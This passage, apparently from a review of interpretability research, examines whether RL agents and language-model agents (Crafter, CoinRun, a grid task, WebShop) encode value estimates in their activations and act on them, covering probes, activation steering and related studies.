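To test this, the researchers took two observations from each of 10,000 episodes, one a fifth of the way through and one four fifths of the way through, and swapped their inventories. In 89% of episodes, the late inventory gave a lower output than the early one in both scenes. Terrain, health and nearby creatures stayed the same within each scene, so the inventory must have caused the difference.

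The researchers used other edits to test whether the critic reflects the rules of the game. For each edit, they decided in advance how the outputs should rank.

| What they varied | Expected result | Share of states that matched |
|---|---|---|
| A diamond and the iron pickaxe needed to mine it | Highest output with both | 96% |
| Iron and the stone pickaxe needed to mine it | Highest output with both | 88% |
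| A plant's ripeness | Higher output if ripe | 99% |
| Visible water, health and thirst | Water adds most when health and water reserves are low | 82% |
| Visible cows, health and hunger | Cows add most when health and food reserves are low | 83% |

The diamond result shows that the critic does not merely associate diamonds with reward. It also shows that an extra pickaxe has competing effects on the critic's output, lowering it as a sign of progress but raising it when there is a diamond to mine.

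The critic usually assigns a lower value to a scene with stone and a wooden pickaxe than to the same scene without the pickaxe, even though the agent needs the pickaxe to collect stone. The study attributes this to the inventory's strong influence. The lower value may be accurate, because an agent without the pickaxe can probably still earn the reward for making one. The study can't show whether it is, because it compares the critic's outputs with expected rankings, not with the returns that the agent would collect.

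### Did the Crafter agent act on these values?

The experiments measured how the edits changed the critic's output, but not how they changed the actor's choices. The best evidence about behaviour is indirect. The agent ended 69% of episodes by walking into lava, which carries no penalty, whereas running out of food or water carries a penalty of 0.1 for each point of health lost.

Entering lava ends the episode with a return of zero, which is better than continuing if the critic predicts a negative return. The prediction was negative in 72% of the states just before the agent entered lava, and in 99% of them food, water or energy was at 2 or below on a scale up to 9. The action agrees with the critic's estimate in those 72%, but in the other 28% the agent entered lava even though the critic did not predict a loss.

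These figures don't show that the estimate caused the action. Low reserves could have lowered the critic's output and separately led the actor to enter lava. The comparison also needs a count of how often the agent stayed out of nearby lava when the prediction was negative. A new agent trained with a penalty of 2 for dying no longer ended episodes by entering lava, and did better on the two hardest achievements. This links the behaviour to the training reward, but retraining changes both the actor and the critic, so it doesn't isolate the critic's effect.

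Running the actor on the edited scenes would be a more direct test. For example, when the researchers removed the iron pickaxe from an agent facing a diamond, they could have recorded whether the agent became less likely to try to mine the diamond. If the critic's output fell but the agent's action stayed the same, only the critic would be accounting for the rule that mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe.

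### Agents with a memory

Recurrent agents can misgeneralise in CoinRun too. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with an LSTM of 256 units that fed both an actor and a critic, and averaged the results over ten training runs. Agents trained with the coin at the end of the level again ran to the end when the coin was in the middle. They earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, so they seem to have collected it only by accident. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find it wherever it was placed.

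Shah and colleagues did not test the critic or the hidden state, so it is unknown whether the actor and critic also disagree in their agents. No published study seems to have repeated the permeable-wall test with a recurrent network.

In another example from Shah and colleagues, an agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know. During training, a partner that knows the order leads the way for part of the episode, and the agent learns to follow the partner and to remember the order after the partner disappears. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following it and did far worse than an agent moving at random, although its observations included the penalties it received.

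Decoding a value estimate from this agent's memory would help explain why. If the estimate stayed high as the penalties accumulated, the agent would be failing to learn from them. If it fell while the agent kept following, the memory would encode that things were going badly, but this would not change what the agent did.

### Running the test on a hidden state

With a feedforward agent, a researcher can delete the coin from one image and read the critic's output again. This isn't enough for a recurrent agent, whose hidden state may still contain information about the coin from earlier images. The researcher would need to run the agent through two copies of a level, one with a coin and one without, and force it to take the same actions in both. Any difference between the hidden states at a given step would then come from the coin.

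The probe can also misgeneralise. A probe fitted in the original levels could use the coin, the wall or the right-hand end to predict the return, so if its output did not depend on the coin in a new level, the fault might lie in the probe rather than the agent. A probe fitted to true returns in levels with moved coins might instead pick up information about the coin that the agent never uses.

One could fit several probes to the critic's output in the original levels, using different layers and random subsets of the data, and then test whether their predictions agree in new levels where the coin has moved. If they disagree, the original data do not determine which direction in the memory represents value. Comparing each probe's predictions with the critic's output in the new levels would show which probes still track it.

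These experiments also need baselines. Allchin divides an agent's success rate by the best rate any player could achieve, and random play already reaches 67% of that maximum on the parity task. A recurrent CoinRun agent likewise needs to be tested with the coin invisible, for comparison. If no probe can find the coin's position in the agent's memory, the researcher should also train the same kind of network to report the position, to check that such a network can represent it.

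The researcher could test whether the actor uses the decoded value by letting the agent pass through the permeable wall and then editing its hidden state. The edit would add the average difference between hidden states recorded beside the wall and beyond it, with a random edit of the same size as a control. If the decoded value rose and the agent still ran right, the actor would probably not be using that value. If the agent stopped, the value might be the cause, but so might anything else in the hidden state that differs between the two places, such as the position of the wall.

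In Crafter, a recurrent agent could remember which achievements it has unlocked instead of inferring them from its inventory. Swapping the inventory late in an episode would test whether it does. If the agent uses its memory, the swap should change its decoded value much less than it changed the feedforward critic's output. An equally large change would mean that the agent still relies on the inventory, even though its memory could track achievements more accurately.

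## Language-model agents that represent value without acting on it

The CoinRun agent ran away from the place its critic valued most. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mismatch in language-model agents. A linear probe on the models' activations could usually identify the best action, even when the model chose a worse one.

### How a transformer's memory differs

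These models are transformers, not recurrent networks. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and stores activations for each one. When it processes a new token, a mechanism called attention takes weighted averages of the activations stored for earlier tokens. The store grows with the text, so a transformer, unlike a recurrent network, doesn't have to compress everything into one fixed-size state.

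Papers on language models often call the activations for one token at one layer a "hidden state", but this is not a memory that the network carries from step to step. If a probe decodes value from these activations, the network may have computed it at that step from the stored text. Editing them also differs from editing a recurrent state, because after a researcher changes the activations at one token, later layers can still attend to unedited activations at earlier tokens. The results in this section therefore apply to recurrent agents only by analogy.

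### A grid and a simulated shop

Luo and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B, whose names give their approximate sizes in billions of weights. In the first task, the model has 24 steps to reach a goal on a 5 × 5 grid with obstacles, and sees only the four adjacent squares. Software adds a list of every square seen so far to each prompt, so the model doesn't have to remember the map. The 7B model reached the goal on 12.6% of 1,400 maps, GPT-OSS on 54.6% and the 32B model on 58.1%.

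The value target for a move is minus the number of steps that would remain after it:

V(s,a) = −d(s_a, g)

Here s_a is the square that action a leads to, g is the goal, and d is the length of the shortest route on the map seen so far, counting unseen squares as free. In one recorded step, the agent is at [1,1], the goal is at [1,4], and an obstacle is between them at [1,2]. Moving left or right leaves 4 steps and moving down leaves 6, so the values are −4, −4 and −6. As a baseline, the researchers ranked moves by Manhattan distance, which counts rows and columns but ignores obstacles, so it would favour moving up into the obstacle.

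Luo and colleagues point out that this target is not strictly a value function, because it doesn't depend on what the agent will do next. If an agent usually fails to reach the goal, the shortest route is a poor predictor of the return the agent will collect.

The second task, WebShop, is a simulated online shop. The model reads a request, such as one for a streaming media player under $340, then has 15 steps to search, open product pages and buy something. Its reward is between 0 and 1, depending on how well the purchase matches the request, and is 0 if it buys nothing. The target here is a true action value under the model's own policy. For each candidate product, the researchers made the model click on it, let the model continue 40 separate times from that point, and averaged the final rewards.

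They sampled 48 actions for each page and kept the page only if the samples included the model's top choice and at least one other product. They then compared the top choice with up to two of the most frequent alternatives.

In the grid, the probe used the activations at the last token of the prompt to predict the values of all four moves. In the shop, the probe used the activations at the tokens that identify each product to predict which of two products had the higher value. Both probes used activations from before the model began writing its answer.

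### A correct probe and a wrong choice

The grid models had information about the map. A linear probe recovered the status of individual squares (free, obstacle or unseen) with at least 96% accuracy, and got all 25 squares right in 72% to 80% of cases. The value probes also worked where a known obstacle forces a detour and Manhattan distance gives the wrong ranking.

Luo and colleagues then checked, at each decision, whether the probe was correct and whether the model's top choice was correct. Some of the figures for "only the model correct" come from subtracting the other three figures from the total.

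| Task and model | Both correct | Only the probe correct | Only the model correct | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen 7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS 20B | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Grid, Qwen 32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| Shop, Qwen 7B | 40.4% | 43.9% | 8.3% | 7.4% |
| Shop, GPT-OSS 20B | 42.5% | 39.8% | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| Shop, Qwen 32B | 40.4% | 39.8% | 9.5% | 10.3% |

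In the grid, the probe was right and the model wrong in 34.2% to 58.3% of states, while the reverse happened in 0.1% to 1.8%. In the shop, only the probe was right in 39.8% to 43.9% of states, and only the model was right in 8.3% to 12.7%. Luo and colleagues call this value-policy dissociation.

The imbalance between the two kinds of disagreement is just the difference in accuracy. With the 7B model in the grid, only the probe was right in 58.3% of cases and only the model in 1.8%. The difference of 56.5 points is also the difference between their overall accuracies, 97.9% and 41.4%. A more informative result is that the probes stayed accurate when the models made mistakes. In the shop, the probe for the 7B model was right in 83% of the cases the model got right and 86% of those it got wrong, so missing information doesn't explain most of the errors.

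The size of the mismatch is harder to interpret. In the shop, the models picked the better product only 49% to 55% of the time, but this excludes pages where a model chose the same product in every sample, and a model may do better on those.

In the grid, one mistake may count many times. The prompt contains the position, the goal, the map and the neighbouring squares, but no list of past moves. If the model always takes its top-ranked move and returns to a square without having seen anything new, it gets the same prompt and makes the same move. The 7B model went back and forth between two actions in 81.2% of its runs. If the evaluated states include such repeats, the 58.3% figure overstates the number of separate mistakes. A recurrent agent could escape this loop because its hidden state might differ on the second visit.

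### Why the probe's direction had little effect

If a model computes a good ranking but doesn't use it, strengthening the ranking might improve its choices. Luo and colleagues first edited the activations along the probe's direction, as in the Sokoban experiments. These edits had little effect on the models' preferences at any layer.

One reason is that the best direction for reading a quantity can differ from the direction in which the activations move when that quantity changes. For example, suppose one unit's activation equals a product's value plus the length of its name, and another's equals the length alone. A probe recovers the value by subtracting the second from the first. The smallest edit that raises the probe's output by 1 adds 0.5 to the first unit and subtracts 0.5 from the second. If a later layer responds to the sum of the two units, this edit doesn't affect it, but a real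 increase of 1 in value would, because it would add 1 to the first unit only.

The size of the edit also matters. When the researchers enlarged the probe edits to match those made by their alternative method, preferences shifted in the intended direction at some layers, but the pattern was inconsistent across tasks.

### Natural Value Transport

The alternative, Natural Value Transport (NVT), starts from the activation changes that accompany differences in value. The researchers collect pairs of cases and record two things for each pair i: the difference in value, Δv_i, and the difference in activations, Δh_i. They then fit a matrix B that predicts the second from the first:

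B = argmin Σ w_i ‖Δh_i − BΔv_i‖² + λ‖B‖²

The w_i are weights for the pairs, and λ controls the penalty on large entries in B. To change the value by δv, the researchers add αBδv to the activations, where α sets the strength. NVT predicts activations from value, which is the reverse of what a probe does.

In the shop, each pair consists of two products on the same page, and Δv is a single number. B is then a vector with a simple formula:

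B = Σ w_i Δv_i Δh_i / (Σ w_i Δv_i² + λ)

This is roughly a weighted average of the activation differences, with the most weight on pairs that differ greatly in value. In the two-unit example, differences in name length would average out if they were unrelated to value, and B would point along the first unit.

In the grid, the two prompts in each pair differ only in one square, which is an obstacle in the first and free in the second. The researchers kept only pairs in which this difference changed the remaining distance for at least one other possible move. The Δv here comes from the value probe's output, not from the true distances.

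They increased α from 0 to 16 and measured how fast this raised the log-odds of the action favoured by the probe against the alternative. NVT raised these log-odds more consistently than the probe edits did, mostly in the later layers. Neither random edits of the same size nor versions of NVT with shuffled data or coordinates consistently reproduced the pattern.

NVT may change more than value. Marking a square as an obstacle changes the model's information about the map as well as the values of its moves, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that other information may change too. The edit could work by making the model act as if there were an obstacle in one direction. To separate this effect from the effect of value, a researcher could change the values of the moves by moving the goal and leaving the obstacles in place.

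### Steering during a task

Luo and colleagues next let the probe choose which action to favour and used NVT to push the model towards it throughout a task.

| Task and model | Episodes | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen 7B | 100 | 14% success | 30% success |
| Grid, GPT-OSS 20B | 100 | 58% success | 64% success |
| Grid, Qwen 32B | 100 | 59% success | 68% success |
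| Shop, Qwen 7B | 671 | 0.473 reward | 0.501 reward |
| Shop, GPT-OSS 20B | 503 | 0.417 reward | 0.458 reward |
| Shop, Qwen 32B | 454 | 0.358 reward | 0.452 reward |

The largest gain in the shop was the 32B model's rise from 0.358 to 0.452. The 0.358 baseline comes from unsteered runs on the same 454 tasks, each with at least one choice between several products. The model's average on all 1,502 tasks was lower, at 0.293, so using that as the baseline would exaggerate the effect. Steering changed 55.1% of this model's evaluated decisions. The model's share of invalid actions also fell from 9.7% to 6.2%, which may account for part of the gain.

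The grid results come from 100 maps, so the gains of 6 and 9 points could be partly due to chance. The researchers also replaced moves into known obstacles or off the grid with the best-scoring valid move. Some of the improvement may come from this correction, unless the unsteered runs had it too.

These gains don't show that the models began to act on their own valuation. The researchers had fitted the probe to correct distances and actual rewards, so steering gave the models guidance based on outside information about the task. In two of the six set-ups, the edit was also at an earlier layer than the one the probe read. Information flows only from earlier layers to later ones within a single token's computation, so in those set-ups the edit can't have repaired a missing connection between the value signal and the choice.

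### Poor use of value or a different goal

Luo and colleagues chose the value targets, and they concede that the agents may evaluate actions in some other way. Any successful probe shows only that the task's value can be computed from the activations, not that this is the model's own valuation. For example, the shop probe might combine signs that a product matches the request, even if the model itself never combines them.

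Some of the choices counted as wrong in the grid may also be reasonable. The target treats unseen squares as free, but the prompt tells the model that "UNKNOWN does not mean free and does not mean obstacle". Suppose a 4-step route crosses an unseen square and a 6-step route uses only squares known to be free. If the unseen square is an obstacle half the time, and an obstacle adds 6 steps, the first route takes 7 steps on average. A cautious agent would take the second route, and the researchers would mark it wrong. But caution can't explain walking back and forth between two squares.

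The rival explanations for a mismatch discussed earlier apply here too, but some are easier to test in a language model because a researcher can change its task by changing the prompt. In the grid task, the model has to reach the marked square in as few steps as possible. A researcher could instead tell it to stay as far from the square as possible, and run the same probe without refitting it. If the probe's output still rises for moves towards the square, the probe is measuring distance to the square. If the output reverses with the instruction, it tracks how good a move is for the current task. A mismatch under both instructions would then be better evidence that the model fails to use a valuation.

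More reasoning should also help distinguish the two explanations. The prompts asked for an action without an explanation, and GPT-OSS ran at its lowest reasoning setting. If a model uses its value estimates poorly because it answers too quickly, more reasoning should reduce the errors. If it has a different goal, more reasoning might instead help it pursue that goal more effectively.

The direction of the errors also helps distinguish an agent that uses its value estimates poorly from one that has a different goal. Poor use could produce scattered mistakes or a habit such as repeating the last move. If the agent has a different goal, its mistakes on new pages should be predictable from a single alternative reward, such as one that favors cheaper products even when they match the request less well.

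The 32B model often failed to buy anything, which makes it a good case for such tests. It made a purchase in 51.5% of shop tasks, and doubling the limit to 30 steps raised this only to 52.8%, so a shortage of steps wasn't the main problem. It might have kept looking for a better match, or failed to act on evidence that it had found a good one. The value probes covered only clicks on products. Comparing the value of buying now with the value of searching further would test the decision the model seems to get wrong.

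### Other signals of value in language models

Four other studies connect language models' activations to value, but they measure different things. *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) looks for an estimate of whether the model is on the right track. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) looks for single units that predict success. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with algorithms that learn from reward. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) uses a probe of a model's activations to help train that same model.

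| Study | Target | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Whether the current approach will succeed | Add the value direction to the activations of Qwen3-8B | More stated confidence, less backtracking and shorter code |
| Xu and colleagues | Whether the final answer is correct | Set 1% of the units in one early layer to zero | Accuracy on maths problems falls from 75.2% to 20.3% on average, against 74.6% for random units |
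| Demircan and colleagues | Q-values and prediction errors of Q-learning agents | Switch off one feature in Llama 3 70B | Worse play that looks less like Q-learning |
| Choi and colleagues | Average reward on a prompt | Use the probe's output as the critic during training | Average benchmark score of 58.10 against 56.75 for a standard method on Qwen3-4B, and 49.92 against 47.96 on OLMo-3-7B |

### The value of a situation and the value of an option

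Jiang and colleagues built their axis from 300 synthetic conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. In the first paragraph written after the player had discovered the rule, they subtracted the average activations before the point where the paragraph satisfies the rule from the average after it. The axis also separated these two parts well in paragraphs for 25 rules that they had not used to build it.

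The axis also worked outside the game. On competition maths problems, activations along it were higher when Qwen3-8B reported that its answer was correct, and dropped when the model wrote phrases such as "Wait" and changed its approach. Pushing the activations towards high value made such phrases rarer, and pushing towards low value made them more common.

However, raising the value of an option in the user's prompt did not make the model choose it. The model picked the option about 38% of the time without steering, and less often when the researchers steered strongly in either direction. Steering along a second direction raised the selection rate from 37.7% to 44.1%. This direction came from the contrast between paragraphs written before and after the player first received positive feedback.

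This would be expected if the value axis resembles V(s) rather than Q(s,a). Like the corridor agent that could stop and take a reward, a model solving a maths problem can use such an estimate to decide whether to continue or try something else. So even when steering leaves one choice unchanged, the model may still use its value estimate for a different decision.

After training on preferences, the axis also often disagreed with the model's choices. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 versions of the model, each to prefer a particular word. On average, they chose their word 88% of the time, up from 27%, but the axis ranked it highest among the options in only 36.2% of cases, up from 21%. Even so, asking a model to use its preferred word in variable names led it to write code with fewer comments, as steering towards high value had done.

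Jiang and colleagues caution that a model's "belief about value" has no precise definition, and that their axis may contain peculiarities of the game they built it from. For example, in a model fine-tuned to recognise evaluations, evaluation prompts scored higher on the axis than ordinary ones, but the reason is unclear. They suggest that the model may associate evaluations with reward, or that the evaluation tasks may simply have clearer criteria for success.

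### What switching off units can show

Xu and colleagues used temporal-difference errors to train a small nonlinear probe to predict whether a model would solve a problem. They then ranked the units by how strongly each was connected to the probe. Fewer than 1% of a layer's units were enough to predict success before the model had written anything, and the researchers call these value neurons.

Setting these units to zero badly reduced the model's accuracy in mathematics, to 1.2% when the units were in layer 5. A network that had lost only its estimate of success should still be able to do much of the arithmetic, so this drop suggests that the units have other functions too. Some units in early layers may have unusually large activations that many later computations depend on, and removing a random 1% of units would usually miss them. A better control would remove units that have equally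 large activations but don't predict success.

Another result from the same paper counts against the simple interpretation. When Xu and colleagues trained the probe on the final outcome alone, removing the units it picked out lowered accuracy by 8.8 points on average, compared with 54.9 points for the units found with temporal-difference training. A unit can therefore help predict success without being very important for achieving it.

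Xu and colleagues also describe "dopamine neurons", named after brain cells that respond to rewards that are better or worse than expected. They searched for units with high peaks when the model unexpectedly solved a problem and low troughs when it unexpectedly failed. One such unit spiked when the model reached a key step and dipped when it made an error. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence consists mainly of individual cases. The search also favours any unit that fluctuates a lot, because it compares the highest point of some traces with the lowest point of others. A more convincing test would check whether the unit's activity matches the prediction error at every step of new problems.

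### Value that may belong to another agent

Demircan and colleagues made that kind of comparison in simpler tasks. In the first task, Llama 3 70B chose left or right twice per episode and had to learn from the points it received, which stayed in its prompt. Its weights stayed fixed, like those of the recurrent bandit players. A Q-learning model predicted Llama's choices better than a model based only on immediate rewards.

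The researchers examined Llama's activations with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to describe activations as combinations of a few active features. One feature had a correlation of 0.58 with the prediction errors of the fitted Q-learning model. Switching it off made Llama earn less and made its choices fit Q-learning less well. Switching off the feature with the weakest correlation did not worsen the fit. The signal matches the behaviour here partly because the Q-values came from a model fitted to Llama's own choices.

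In the second task, Llama read a record of another agent learning to cross a 5 × 5 grid and predicted its next move. Llama's features correlated with that agent's Q-values and prediction errors, and switching off four of them made Llama's predictions much worse. Llama used these value estimates only to predict the other agent's moves, so a researcher who found the same features in an acting agent couldn't assume that they represented its own goal.

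In a third task, which involved no reward, Llama read a random walk through a network of words and predicted the next word. Some features tracked the errors of an algorithm that learns which words tend to follow later, and removing one of these features lowered Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. Features that resemble prediction errors can thus help a model learn regular sequences even without reward.

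### An actor's activations as a critic

Choi and colleagues put decoded value to practical use. In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the algorithm compares the reward for each answer with a baseline b, the expected reward on that prompt:

advantage = R − b

If a model solves a problem 80% of the time, its expected reward b is 0.8, so a correct answer has an advantage of 0.2 and a wrong one −0.8. Training a critic as large as the model to estimate b takes a lot of compute, and averaging over many answers to the same prompt leaves room for fewer prompts. Choi and colleagues instead estimated b with a linear probe on the model's activations and its uncertainty about each token, and updated the probe throughout training.

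The model writes two answers to each prompt, and a probe predicts the baseline for each answer from the activations recorded during the other. If the probe read the activations for the same answer, it might detect that the answer was wrong and predict a reward near zero. The advantage would then also be near zero, and the model would learn little from its mistake. In a test on mathematics, predicting each baseline from the answer's own activations lowered the average score from 50.1 to 40.7. Training with a separate full-size critic gave 49.3.

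Both the value estimate and the greater variety of prompts contributed to the gain. A method that also used two answers per prompt, but used each answer's actual reward as the baseline for the other, scored 56.42 on Qwen3-4B and 48.32 on OLMo-3-7B, below the probe-based method on both.

As with the value network of Song and colleagues, an actor's activations contained enough information about value to improve its training. Neither result shows that the actor uses this information to choose actions.
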